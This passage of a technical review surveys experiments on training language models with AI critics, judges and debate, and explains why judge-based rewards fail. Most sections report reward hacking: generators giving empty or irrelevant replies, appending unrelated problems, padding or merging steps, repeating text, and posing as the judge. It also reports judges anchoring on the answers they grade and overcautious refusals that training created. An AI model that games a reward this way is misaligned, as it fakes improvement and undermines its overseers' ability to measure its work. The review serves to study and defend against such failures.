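Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American school competition. The critic's score was the only reward. One run used a smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork critic, and the other used the same Qwen critic as the fixed tests.

With the Skywork critic, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy on the same problems never exceeded 3–4%. With the Qwen critic, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The generator had learned to answer every problem with the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

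The Qwen critic was trained to find errors, and it did not misread that sentence, which contained no mathematics and no errors. The fault was in using the critic's score as the whole reward, because a model can most reliably avoid mistakes by attempting nothing.

The generator trained on the Skywork critic did write full solutions, so Tiwari and colleagues tested whether its higher scores came from content or style. They rephrased its solutions to AIME 2025 problems, which it had not trained on, without changing the mathematics.

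| Solutions to AIME 2025 problems | Average score from the Skywork critic |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, then rephrased | 0.472 |

Training raised the score by 0.395, and rephrasing the solutions lowered it by 0.169, or 43% of the gain. The researchers attribute this share to style. The other 57% does not necessarily reflect better reasoning, since rephrasing would leave other features in place, such as a solution's length or the number of formulas in it. The researchers also did not report scores for rephrased solutions from before training, which would show how much rephrasing lowers scores in general.

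In the fixed tests, rephrasing lowered the larger Skywork critic's scores by only 0.02. If the smaller version is similar, wording had little effect on its scores for ordinary solutions, but the generator learned to use wording that had a large effect. A test on solutions written before training would not have revealed this weakness.

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current process reward models are "fluency detectors" and do not verify reasoning, but this description fits the Skywork critic better than the Qwen critic. Their own table contradicts it for the Qwen critic, which sharply marked down fluent solutions with mismatched numbers or unfounded assumptions. The Qwen critic's training run did not reward fluent mathematics either, since one empty sentence was enough for a perfect score. The Skywork critic took off only 0.15 for an unfounded assumption, and the generator could raise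 its scores through wording. But it also took off 0.45 for mismatched numbers, an error that a check of fluency alone would miss.

The choice of generator and problems also limits the result. A model with 1.5 billion parameters solves almost none of the AIME problems, so training had hardly any correct solutions to reinforce. An answer checker would have given most groups all-zero rewards and taught the generator little. The critic still scored some wrong solutions above others, and training amplified whatever distinguished the higher-scoring ones. The theory also predicts that errors the critic accepts will dominate on very hard problems. The runs are good evidence that high scores can accompany failure, but they provide little evidence about problems that the generator can sometimes solve.

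### Why adding up step scores fails

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained three Qwen models as generators on easier problems, about 8,000 of them from MATH. Two of the generators could already solve over 70% of a test set from the same source. The critic was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the human labels in PRM800K. Its average F1 on ProcessBench was 57.5, one point above the critic that Zhang and colleagues had trained on the same labels.

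Their method, called PURE, changes how training turns step scores into credit. Reinforcement learning normally credits each step with the sum of the scores from that step onward. The table applies this rule to a nine-step solution from one of their training runs, in which the first three steps state a plan and the other six carry it out. A negative score means the critic rates the step as wrong. The last column uses the minimum instead of the sum.

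| Step | Critic's score | Credit by sum | Credit by minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plan) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 (plan) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3 (plan) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

When credit is assigned by the sum, training makes the plan more likely and every step of the work less likely, including the two that the critic scored highly. The critic judged the steps reasonably, but the rule for assigning credit caused the problem. Generators trained this way learned to plan without solving. Asked to compute a sum of three trigonometric terms, one listed seven steps describing which identities to apply and never calculated anything.

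With the minimum, the credit for step *t* in a solution of *n* steps is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

where *r* is a step's score and *w* is the lowest-scoring step. Steps up to and including the worst one share its score, because they led to it, and later steps get nothing. A generator can't raise this credit by adding more good steps. To avoid rewriting the training code, Cheng and colleagues first replaced each score with

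$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

and then summed as usual. When *T* is close to zero, the worst step keeps its score and the others become zero, so the sum equals the minimum. They set *T* to 0.1 in training, which gives an approximation.

With the sum, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five test sets had fallen from 39.5% to about 30%. This happened even when some problems also had a reward for correct answers. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps.

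### What a few checked answers add

Cheng and colleagues compared three rewards, using the minimum whenever a reward included step scores. In the last column of the table, every problem had step scores, but only about 800 problems, a tenth of the total, also had a reward for the right answer. The figures are average percentages of correct answers on the five test sets.

| Generator | Before training | Step scores only | Checked answers only | Step scores and 10% checked answers |
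|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

Step scores alone worked about as well as checked answers, and runs that included step scores reached the same accuracy on MATH problems in about 30% of the training steps. Adding a few checked answers to the step scores gave the best result for all three generators. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, almost all of the lead over step scores alone came from one set of 40 problems, of which the model solved 33 instead of 24. On the other four sets, it averaged about 46% with the checked answers and 45% without them.

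These results also come from the best checkpoint saved during each run. Every run on step scores alone eventually failed, so someone without known answers would have had to guess when to stop training. In one such run, accuracy dropped sharply at training step 270 while the critic's reward kept rising. The generator had begun to reply with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all.

Cheng and colleagues explain this by noting that the critic scores each step without seeing what follows, so it can't detect that a harmless opening is the whole response. Using the lowest step score as the reward probably contributes too, because each extra step is another chance of a low score, and a response without mathematics contains nothing for the critic to mark down. Tiwari and colleagues also used the minimum with a Qwen critic, and their generator ended up behaving in much the same way. Using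 the minimum therefore removes the incentive to pad a solution but may create an incentive to omit the solution altogether.

The critic's labels seem to affect how soon hacking occurs. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compares two critics that differed only in their training procedure, one with supervised labels and one without. Hacking occurred with both, but much later with the unsupervised critic. The trivial form of hacking, with empty or nonsensical responses, disappeared when a third critic had supervised training on the unsupervised critic's labels. This suggests that the pattern in the labels mattered more than the training algorithm.

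In the main runs of Cheng and colleagues, answer checks kept the generator from drifting into empty replies. But training still failed in another run with Qwen2.5-7B, in which the researchers kept the checks and doubled the weight of the step scores. At training step 361, some long and highly repetitive responses began to pass the answer checker. By step 365, rewards and accuracy had collapsed.

The timing suggests that rewarding these responses caused the collapse, although the researchers did not isolate the cause. The checker assessed only the answer, and the critic had not learned from its training data to penalise repetition. Giving the repetitive responses a reward of zero hardly helped, because the generator began to repeat itself in near-synonyms that the repetition detector missed.

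### How generators exploited the number and form of steps

*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) used a critic that explains and marks each step in writing, then gives a yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution. To create the critic's training data, Qwen3-32B checked each solution 16 times without seeing the known answer, and the majority decided each step's label. The critic had 14 billion parameters, and the generator was Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

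The simplest reward was the critic's final verdict, 1 for yes and 0 for no. Within 50 to 100 training steps, the reward reached 1.0, while accuracy on MATH and AIME problems dropped to nearly zero. The generator had learned to attempt the given problem and then add an unrelated one that it could solve. On a problem whose correct answer was 204 minutes, the generator answered 2.5, then multiplied a small matrix by −1/2, and received a reward of 1.

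Rahman and colleagues stopped this with a format check. A solution received the verdict as its reward only if it had a single answer section, a single boxed answer and no text after the answer. Otherwise the reward was zero.

They also tried three ways of including the marks for individual steps, each of which gave the generator a new opening:

- **Step average.** The reward was 0.4*k*/*n* + 0.6*y*, where the critic marked *k* of *n* steps correct and *y* was its verdict. The generator split simple operations into many steps. On one problem its solution grew from 19 steps to 39 between training steps 80 and 270. If a solution has two bad steps, this raises the share of good ones from 89% to 95% without correcting anything.
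- **Selective advantage.** Correct steps in accepted solutions became more likely and wrong steps in rejected solutions less likely, while all other steps were left alone. Here, too, solutions grew longer and longer. The critic found few of the errors in long solutions, so the selection stopped having much effect.
- **Step marks divided by the number of steps.** Each correct step earned 1/*n*, added to a reward for the verdict. The generator put its entire solution into one step, which then earned the full mark.

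The last two failures occurred when the reward had no penalty based on the number of steps. Selective advantage still gave the highest average accuracy on MATH and two years of AIME problems, at 44.0%. The verdict with a format check reached 41.1%, about the same as the divided step marks. The step average had the lowest accuracy.

The critic's verdict combined with a format check was the simplest reward design that worked. It raised average accuracy on six test sets from 34.5% to 47.4%, compared with 43.9% for training on known answers. The critic-trained generator also led on all six sets when the researchers averaged 16 attempts at each problem, with a mean of 45.2% against 41.4%, so the advantage was not just luck on a few AIME problems. Random rewards brought no improvement, so training alone does not explain the gain.

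A critic may outperform an answer key because it can reject a right answer reached by bad reasoning. But this critic was also trained on verdicts from a larger, newer Qwen model, and the comparison does not separate the two explanations. The critic examined the steps before reaching its verdict, but the successful reward did not score them individually, so the generator could no longer gain reward by changing the number of steps.

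### Paying for good reasoning only when the outcome is right

Another way to use a critic is to let its score count only for solutions that have passed an independent test. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, did this for programming. Their reward for a response is

$$R = F + O + \mathbb{1}[O=1]\,Q$$

where *F* is 1 if the format is valid, *O* is 1 if the program passes all its tests, and *Q* is the critic's score for the reasoning, between 0 and 1. The indicator in front of *Q* is the gate. It is 1 when the program passes and 0 otherwise. The critic scores the reasoning as a whole, not step by step.

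Without the gate, a failing program whose reasoning looks perfect receives the same reward as a passing program with worthless reasoning. The gate removes the reasoning reward from failing programs, while every passing program still receives at least as much as the best failing program could have received without the gate.

A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model generated the critic's training data by writing reasoning for each problem and then producing improved and damaged versions. The critic, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, learned to score the better version higher. It was still weak at judging unaltered reasoning, scoring the sounder reasoning higher in 62.6% of 219 pairs that the researchers had checked by hand. Guessing would give 50%.

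Even so, it improved training. The table gives average accuracy on four programming benchmarks and three mathematics sets. For mathematics, Fan and colleagues used the same critic with a different generator.

| | Before training | Outcome reward only | Outcome reward and gated critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 50.4 | 54.9 | 58.5 |
| Mathematics | 24.5 | 48.0 | 51.5 |

The gain in mathematics is less certain. Accuracy on MATH500, the largest of the three sets, was 83.0% with or without the critic, and most of the average improvement came from solving two more AIME problems.

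Fan and colleagues also removed the gate and added the critic's score to the other rewards. The critic's score rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 training steps, but the generator stopped getting better at programming. A softer gate, which multiplied the critic's score by the share of tests passed, did better than plain addition but worse than the strict gate. With the strict gate, the critic's score rose slowly and accuracy improved along with it.

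The gate does not prevent the critic's errors from affecting the comparison between solutions that pass. Suppose all eight programs in a GRPO group pass their tests, and the critic scores the reasoning of seven at 0.50 and one at 0.52. Dividing by the standard deviation turns this small difference into an advantage of about 2.65, the same as a single correct solution would receive among seven wrong ones. The training signal from such a group comes entirely from the critic's scores. This can be useful, since an outcome reward alone would provide no signal, but it also rewards any style the critic overrates as long as the programs keep passing.

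A gate is also only as reliable as the test that controls it. In *H²R*, Tu, Li and Wen (2026) applied a gate to mathematical proofs. A language-model judge both decided whether each proof was correct and scored its reasoning. Accuracy on 46 held-out problems was 45.7% with a strict gate, 41.3% with a soft one and 39.1% with none, so the strict gate's advantage over no gate was three problems. Their clearer finding is that, without a gate, 34.2% of the responses judged incorrect scored at least 3 out of 5 for reasoning. But the gate still opens when the judge wrongly accepts a proof.

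In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), the generator writes more solutions than training needs, and the critic's step scores help decide which ones to keep. The reward for each kept solution depends only on its outcome. A critic's mistake can therefore remove a useful solution from the batch or leave in a poor one, but it can't make training reward a wrong answer.

### Which designs raised accuracy

Accuracy improved when training combined step scores by taking their minimum, at least until the generator began to give empty replies. Adding a few checked answers improved it further. Accuracy also improved when training used the critic's verdict with a format check, and when a score for reasoning counted only after the program had passed its tests. The reward rose while accuracy stagnated or collapsed when training used unrestricted step scores on very hard problems, verdicts without a format check,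 or scores added regardless of the outcome.

In the successful runs, the generator could not keep increasing its reward by changing the length or arrangement of its text. Most also had a requirement that the critic's score could not override, such as a correct answer, a program that passes its tests or a valid format. Requiring correct answers on a tenth of the problems did not make up for the poor credit assignment caused by summing step scores.

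Almost all of this evidence comes from checking final answers and running program tests. None of the runs had experts grade the reasoning steps before and after training, as Uesato and colleagues did, so higher accuracy does not show that the reasoning became sounder. This matters most on hard problems, where solutions with right answers often contain a wrong step.

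## Training a model on its own or a related model's verdicts

The runs with process reward models did not settle whether a critic does harm simply by being related to the model it grades. Zhou (2026) provides a more direct test in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, in which one model writes answers, judges them without a reference answer, and learns from its own verdicts.

### One model as generator and judge

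The main runs used Qwen3-4B and problems from GSM8K. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 training problems and then scored them for correctness. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected ones to the same problem, then trained on these pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the accepted answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. As an independent check, Zhou compared the generator's answers to 1,319 test problems with the known answers.

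Zhou also turned off the generator's reasoning mode and made it reply in a fixed format, with only a final answer and a trace of its working. This kept accuracy near 20%, although the same model solved about 84% of similar problems when it could reason at length. Zhou kept accuracy low deliberately, so that there would be wrong answers for the judge to wrongly accept.

| | Before training | After training |
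|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepts | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Answers that are right | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Wrong answers the judge accepts | 65.1% | 90.6% |

The first two rows average three runs, and the last row comes from one of those runs. The judge was poor from the start, accepting about 96% of right answers but also 65% of wrong ones, which gives a verifier gain of about 7 points. Training achieved none of that gain, and afterwards the judge accepted so many answers that the verifier gain fell to about 1 point.

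In a control experiment, Zhou kept the method and data but rewarded answers that matched the known correct answers. The gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy stayed about the same, so the inflation came from the judge's verdicts and not from DPO. However, accuracy rose by only 3 points even with correct labels, which makes the flat accuracy in the main runs less surprising.

The difference between the judge's pass rate and the generator's accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so it can be small even when the judge accepts many of them. When the generator could reason, the difference after training was only about 9 points, but the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers.

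Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Google's Gemma-3-12B as both generator and judge. In three runs, the judge's pass rate rose from 65% by 16, 21 and 16 points, while accuracy on 256 test problems stayed at about 24%. The judge's false positive rate rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%. In the other two runs, the pass rate fell by 5 points and 1 point. All five runs started from the same model and differed only in their random seed, so chance partly determines whether the generator learns to exploit the judge's weakness.

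### Answers that misled other families too

If the judge accepted these errors because it shared them with the generator, a judge from another model family should have caught more of them. Zhou had several judges score Qwen3-4B's wrong answers from before and after training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the generator itself) | 65% | 91% |
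| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama all accept | 44% | 55% |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers after training, although only Qwen3-4B had supplied the reward. Gemma, which is unrelated to the generator, accepted slightly more of them than the generator did. This result is the main evidence against the idea that judges fail because they are related to the generator.

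The increases look larger for the Qwen judges (20 to 25 points) than for Gemma (15) and Llama (9), but Gemma had little room to rise. It rejected 24% of the wrong answers before training and 8% afterwards. Its rejection rate therefore fell by about two thirds, compared with falls of 73% for the generator and 60% for Qwen3-8B. Only Llama's rejection rate fell much less, and one family is not enough to separate the effect of being related to the generator from the effect of Llama's greater strictness.

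Requiring judges from all three families to accept an answer was hardly better than using Llama alone. The panel accepted 55% of the wrong answers, compared with the 47% it would have accepted if the judges had made their mistakes independently. When Zhou used the panel's unanimous verdict as the reward, the share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy did not change. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not used in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%.

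Zhou also trained the Qwen generator on Llama's verdicts alone. On a subset of 128 test problems, pass rate and accuracy ended up 40 points apart, compared with 61 when the generator judged itself. Much of the gap between these two results probably existed before training, since the judges' acceptance rates on the full test set imply starting differences of about 33 points for Llama and 51 for Qwen. Llama may have done better mainly because it was stricter, rather than because it was unrelated to the generator.

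The overlap between families also appeared in programming problems, where the generator could reason normally and there was no training. Qwen3-1.7B accepted 45% of its own wrong programs, while Gemma accepted 60% of the same programs and the larger Qwen3-8B accepted 26%. All three models accepted the same 16% of these programs, 2.4 times the rate expected if their mistakes were independent.

### Solving the problem before judging

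Changing the judge's procedure mattered far more than changing its model family. The table shows how many wrong answers Qwen3-4B accepted after self-training under four procedures. The first and last figures come from the full test set and the others from the 128-problem subset.

| What the judge did | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Scored the answer in front of it | 90.6% |
| Followed an instruction to solve the problem itself and reject when unsure | 71.9% |
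| Wrote down its own answer first, with the other answer in view | 1.2% |
| Solved the problem without seeing the other answer | 1.0% |

Under the last two procedures, an answer passed only if it matched the judge's own. When the judge solved the problem without seeing the answer it was grading, it still passed 97% of the correct answers.

The Gemma runs gave a similar result with a judge from a different model family. Qwen3-4B accepted 62% and 64% of Gemma's wrong answers in two of the affected runs when it scored them directly. When it first solved the problems without seeing those answers, it accepted only 1 or 2 of 196. Zhou attributes the high acceptance rates to anchoring, in which the answer a judge has just read influences its verdict.

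A judge model may miss errors in a worked answer because it generates each word from all the text before it, so it can easily continue by following the answer's steps. It may then check that each line follows from the last without checking whether those steps suit the problem. For example, a solution may add two quantities correctly when it should have subtracted them. Telling the judge to recompute the answer does not prevent this, because its working can drift towards the number already in the prompt. If the judge writes down its own answer first, that result is fixed, and an exact comparison will then show any mismatch.

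Zhou supports the anchoring explanation with a bound. A judge that reaches its own answer independently accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so its false positive rate can't exceed its error rate on those problems. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems, so if it judged independently, it should accept at most about 7% of wrong answers. It accepted roughly ten times as many when instructed to recompute.

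But this comparison is fair only if the judge solved problems equally well in both conditions. In the Gemma runs, the judge that solved the problem first could reason for up to 2,048 tokens, while the one that scored directly had 256. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the higher token limit. The experiment shows that the combined procedure helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from committing to an answer before judging.

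Solving first also requires a judge that can solve the problem. In another programming test, judges chose among 16 programs written by Qwen3-1.7B, and Zhou measured how much more often the judges accepted the chosen programs than those programs passed hidden tests. Solving first reduced this gap from 38 to 23 percentage points for Qwen3-8B but increased it from 59 to 64 points for Qwen3-1.7B, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

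A judge that solved each problem before grading the answer prevented the inflation when its verdicts were used as the training reward. In three runs with Qwen3-4B, this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but accuracy stayed about the same. The judge's own solution in effect serves as an answer key, so the method cannot grade a proof in the same way, and it gives full credit to a right answer reached through bad reasoning.

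### What relatedness can still explain

When a judge solves the problem first, a generator can raise the false positive rate only by making the same mistakes as the judge, not by making its answers look more convincing. Related models may share many of these mistakes from the start.

Zhou's runs were unlikely to show such an effect. The generator and judge had the same weights, but the generator was right about 20% of the time with its reasoning mode off, while the judge was right 93% of the time with reasoning on. Most of the generator's errors were therefore ones the same model could avoid when it was able to reason. Zhou acknowledges that the protection would weaken if the two models' errors were strongly correlated.

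A judge without such an advantage may catch few errors by solving the problem first, since the models that Jin and colleagues tested on medical images mostly repeated their mistakes. A judge's relatedness to the model it grades may thus affect which errors remain after the judge solves the problem itself more than it affects whether a convincing answer can mislead the judge.

### What a generator takes over from its judge

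A critic's mistakes on training problems do more damage if the generator carries them over to new problems. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) studied this in 814 training runs with short factual questions. There was no reasoning to grade, but the simple task let Yue and Vance trace what the generator had learned from individual verdicts.

The generators, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, received a reward of 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected, and 0.5 for "I don't know". Each run used GRPO with a drift penalty on 750 training questions. The main judges were four open models from different developers, each with 9 to 13 billion parameters.

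At their normal settings, these judges accepted many wrong answers, and the generators learned to answer almost everything. Yue and Vance therefore raised the confidence the judges needed to accept an answer. This caused a new problem, which was clearest in questions about the capitals of former states.

Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered twelve training questions about the capitals of former states, but a strict Qwen judge rejected eleven of the answers. After training on the judge's verdicts, Llama responded "I don't know" when asked for 98% of the 187 other former-state capitals it had previously given correctly, including Rome for the Roman Empire. It still answered nearly all questions about present-day capitals. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama correctly answered 94% of the questions it had declined, so training had made it decline them without removing its ability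 to answer.

To test whether those few verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a fixed grader and changed only its verdicts on the twelve answers. Llama refused 5% of new questions about the capitals of former states when a fairly lenient version of the grader accepted all twelve answers, and 90% when that version rejected them all.

Yue and Vance call this rejection of right answers a blind spot, although the blind spots discussed so far are errors that the judge accepts. Wrong answers that the judge accepted hardly carried over to new questions. On training questions, a judge accepted its own generator's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points. A generator can't use a false answer it learned about one person to answer a question about another.

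Anything the generator could detect in a new question or repeat in a new answer did carry over. For example, when a grader rewarded long wrong answers, answers to new questions became longer in all eight runs. This helps reconcile the results with Zhou's, where the generator's wrong answers to new problems also became more acceptable to judges. A faulty step such as dividing by a quantity that might be zero can recur in many problems, so it would probably carry over more like a writing habit than a wrong fact, though Yue and Vance did not test this.

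The generators also learned little from the graders about which answers were right. As a baseline, the researchers sampled 32 answers from the untrained model and had it abstain where the samples disagreed most. At the same abstention rate, generators trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this baseline on a 100-point scale, and those trained with Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger judge, scored 0.3 points above it. The graders' knowledge corrected about one in a hundred of the answers the generators gave.

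### Juries and the model's own majority vote

Combining judges by majority vote does not remove a bias they share. Yue and Vance combined five judges this way, and the resulting jury classified answers as right or wrong more accurately than any single judge. But when they made the jury as strict as the single judges, it rejected ten or eleven of the twelve former-state answers, depending on the generator. The models trained on its verdicts then refused most questions in that category.

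They also tried a grader with no outside knowledge, the generator's own majority vote. Before training, they sampled 32 answers to each question from the generator. If at least 20 agreed, they treated that answer as correct. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know." The table compares these graders on PopQA, a set of questions about well-known people, places and works. The reward columns use the same scoring as in training, but against the true answers and on a scale of 0 to 100.

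| Grader used in training | Reward, Qwen | Reward, Llama | Former-state capitals refused, Qwen | Former-state capitals refused, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 65.3 | 80.7 | – | – |
| Answer key | 71.4 | 83.7 | 0% | 2% |
| Own majority vote | 71.2 | 82.9 | 9% | 11% |
| Qwen judge that accepts 35% of answers | 66.9 | 69.0 | 82% | 98% |
| Jury of five that accepts 35% of answers | 65.5 | 67.6 | 85% | 95% |

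Averaged across both generators and three sets of questions, training on the model's own vote came within 0.2 points of training on the answer key. Shared errors may have done little harm here, even though the model was grading itself, because the training was meant to teach it when to abstain, and agreement among its answers was a good guide to that. The researchers also fixed the votes before training, so the model could not learn to influence them.

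The method did worse when the model was often confident and wrong. For Qwen on TriviaQA, another set of factual questions, answers with 20 to 25 votes were right only 47% of the time, and training on the vote scored 3.4 points lower than training on the answer key. Requiring 27 votes eliminated this difference, but finding the right threshold requires some questions with known answers.

A majority vote also cannot correct an error that the model makes nearly every time. On a reasoning problem with no option to abstain, the vote would reward the most common answer, right or wrong. In the hard problem invented earlier, the generator's most common error would probably win the vote.

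### Debate with a weaker judge

The critics described so far are given an answer without any objections to it. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having a second model argue against the first, so that a weaker judge only has to decide between them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested a version of this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or training on scores from a model.

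The generator was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. The problems resembled those of AIME. One round of debate went as follows:

1. The generator wrote a solution.
2. An opponent read the solution and wrote a short critique. The opponent was the same model as the generator, with a different prompt.
3. The judge read the question, the solution and the critique, and decided eight times whether the final answer was right.
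4. The generator's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the opponent's was the share against it. Both sets of rewards updated the same weights.

The comparison runs had no opponent, and the judge read only the solution. Another run used an answer checker as the reward, to show what training could achieve with correct labels.

Kenton and colleagues measured reward hacking by how well the judge's verdicts matched the known answers as training went on. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient,

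$$\text{MCC} = (t-f)\,\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{v(1-v)}}$$

where *t* and *f* are again the shares of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, *a* is the generator's accuracy, and *v* is the share of all answers that the judge accepts. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. They treated a falling coefficient as a sign of reward hacking.

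The coefficient can also fall because the generator improves. If a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, its coefficient drops from 0.61 to 0.49 when the generator's accuracy rises from 50% to 90%. But accuracy changed much less in these runs. When accuracy rises from 65% to 75%, the same judge's coefficient drops only from 0.62 to 0.60, so this can't explain a steady decline.

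| Training reward | Highest accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Answer checker | 77.3% |

With the judge alone, accuracy and the coefficient later fell while the reward kept rising. With debate, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer and accuracy remained near its peak. Avoiding this decline matters more than the 2-point difference between the peaks, because a developer without known answers can't tell when to stop training.

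In the single-judge runs, the generator began reward hacking in an unusually blatant way, by adding comments in which it pretended to be the judge or an opponent. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and the judge's assessments were becoming shorter and more superficial. The generator did not do this in the debate runs, though it still took mathematical shortcuts.

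The opponent could also mislead the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at great length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words, and they believe that debate training without some such limit will probably lead to judge hacking. When they weakened the judge by removing its reasoning and shortening its responses, the opponent invented quotations from the solution. Letting the generator reply then raised accuracy close to the level reached with the standard judge and no reply.

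Part of debate's stability may come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the generator to write solutions. Slower updates could delay reward hacking even without a useful opponent. Debate's small advantage in peak accuracy is also less certain than the paper reports, because its statistics treat several attempts at the same problem as independent.

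The experiment did not include an unrelated judge or opponent, but it suggests that a model with the generator's weights can produce useful objections when it is rewarded for finding faults. In a separate experiment with known answers, the opponent also learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones fairly well. It was much slower to learn how to convince the judge of the truth, so some errors may remain because the judge cannot follow a correct objection.

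### Rescoring with an unrelated judge

Developers can train a model with a related judge and evaluate the result with an unrelated one. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, did this when training a Qwen3.5-9B model through conversations with a simulated dementia patient. A much larger Qwen model scored whole conversations for the training reward and flagged unsafe ones. Other rewards were based on changes in the patient's distress and resistance to care.

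In the final evaluation, Claude Opus 4.7 scored conversations from 200 scenarios that had not appeared in training. This judge was chosen from another model family so that a shared style would not inflate the scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, average caregiving quality was 0.57 after the model had only imitated example conversations, 0.67 after ordinary GRPO and 0.82 with the new training method. Six caregivers and four other experts also preferred the new method's conversations to those of the baselines.

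The outside scores make it less likely that the model had only learned to produce responses that Qwen scores highly. But Zhou's results show that an unrelated judge can also give higher scores when a model has not improved. Based on the acceptance rates given earlier, Llama would have accepted about 5 percentage points more of Qwen3-4B's answers after self-training than before, and Gemma about 12 points more, although accuracy had not improved. The human comparison is therefore stronger support for the caregiver model than another judge's score, even though it covers conversation and not reasoning.

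### Related and unrelated judges of equal skill

To isolate the effect of relatedness, an experiment has to compare related and unrelated critics that are equally good at the task. It also needs at least two generators, because one critic may be worse for every generator, not just for the one it is unrelated to. Lu and colleagues compared many pairs of models but did not train on the verdicts. Zhou trained with judges from different families, but the judges differed in strictness and skill. The debate and caregiver experiments each used a single judge for the training reward.

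Yue and Vance's runs come close to this design, though they did not set out to study relatedness. They trained both generators, Qwen and Llama, with each of four judges and adjusted every judge to accept about half of the untrained generator's answers. At that setting, the judges made similar numbers of mistakes. They rejected 26–28% of Qwen's right answers and accepted 4–8% of its wrong ones. For Llama, the figures were 41–42% and 6–8%. Of the eight pairs, only the Qwen judge and Qwen generator were related.

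| Judge | Reward, Qwen generator | Reward, Llama generator |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.4 | 74.3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 72.2 | 77.8 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 71.2 | 77.2 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 72.5 | 78.0 |

The Qwen judge gave the worst result with both the Qwen and Llama generators. If relatedness had added to the harm, the Qwen judge should have fallen further below the average of the other judges with the Qwen generator than with Llama. But the gap was 1.6 points with Qwen and 3.4 points with Llama.

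These strict judges accepted few wrong answers, so the comparison is mostly about right answers they rejected. Shared blind spots would matter more at the judges' normal settings, where the Qwen and Mistral judges each accepted about a third of the Qwen generator's wrong answers and half of Llama's. At these settings, the related judge again did no worse than the unrelated one. The Qwen generator answered 31% of new questions wrongly after training with the Qwen judge and 32% after training with the Mistral judge. For Llama, the figures were 18% and 17%.

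This evidence is weak because the experiment had only one pair of related models, two to six runs for each combination and no reasoning to grade. A small effect could easily have gone unnoticed, and a judge that overlooks the generator's faulty steps might behave differently from one that misjudges its facts. Still, relatedness did not produce a large effect when the judges were about equally skilled.

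## How the critic's strength and method affect training

If a critic's relation to the generator matters less than its skill and method, a stronger critic should remain more reliable during training. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tested this by training the same small generators with judges of different sizes and families.

### Stronger and weaker judges

The generators were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. After training on 2,000 GSM8K solutions, they solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems when they always chose the most likely next token. Each judge saw a problem and a solution but not the known answer. It was asked whether the final answer was right and wrote no reasoning before responding. The reward came from the probability it gave to "Yes" over "No". Wang tested eight judges in twelve pairings and ran each pairing two to four times.

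Wang measured a judge's skill by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random right solution above a random wrong one (0.5 would be guessing). To calculate false positive rates, Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of right solutions before training. These are the results for the smaller generator:

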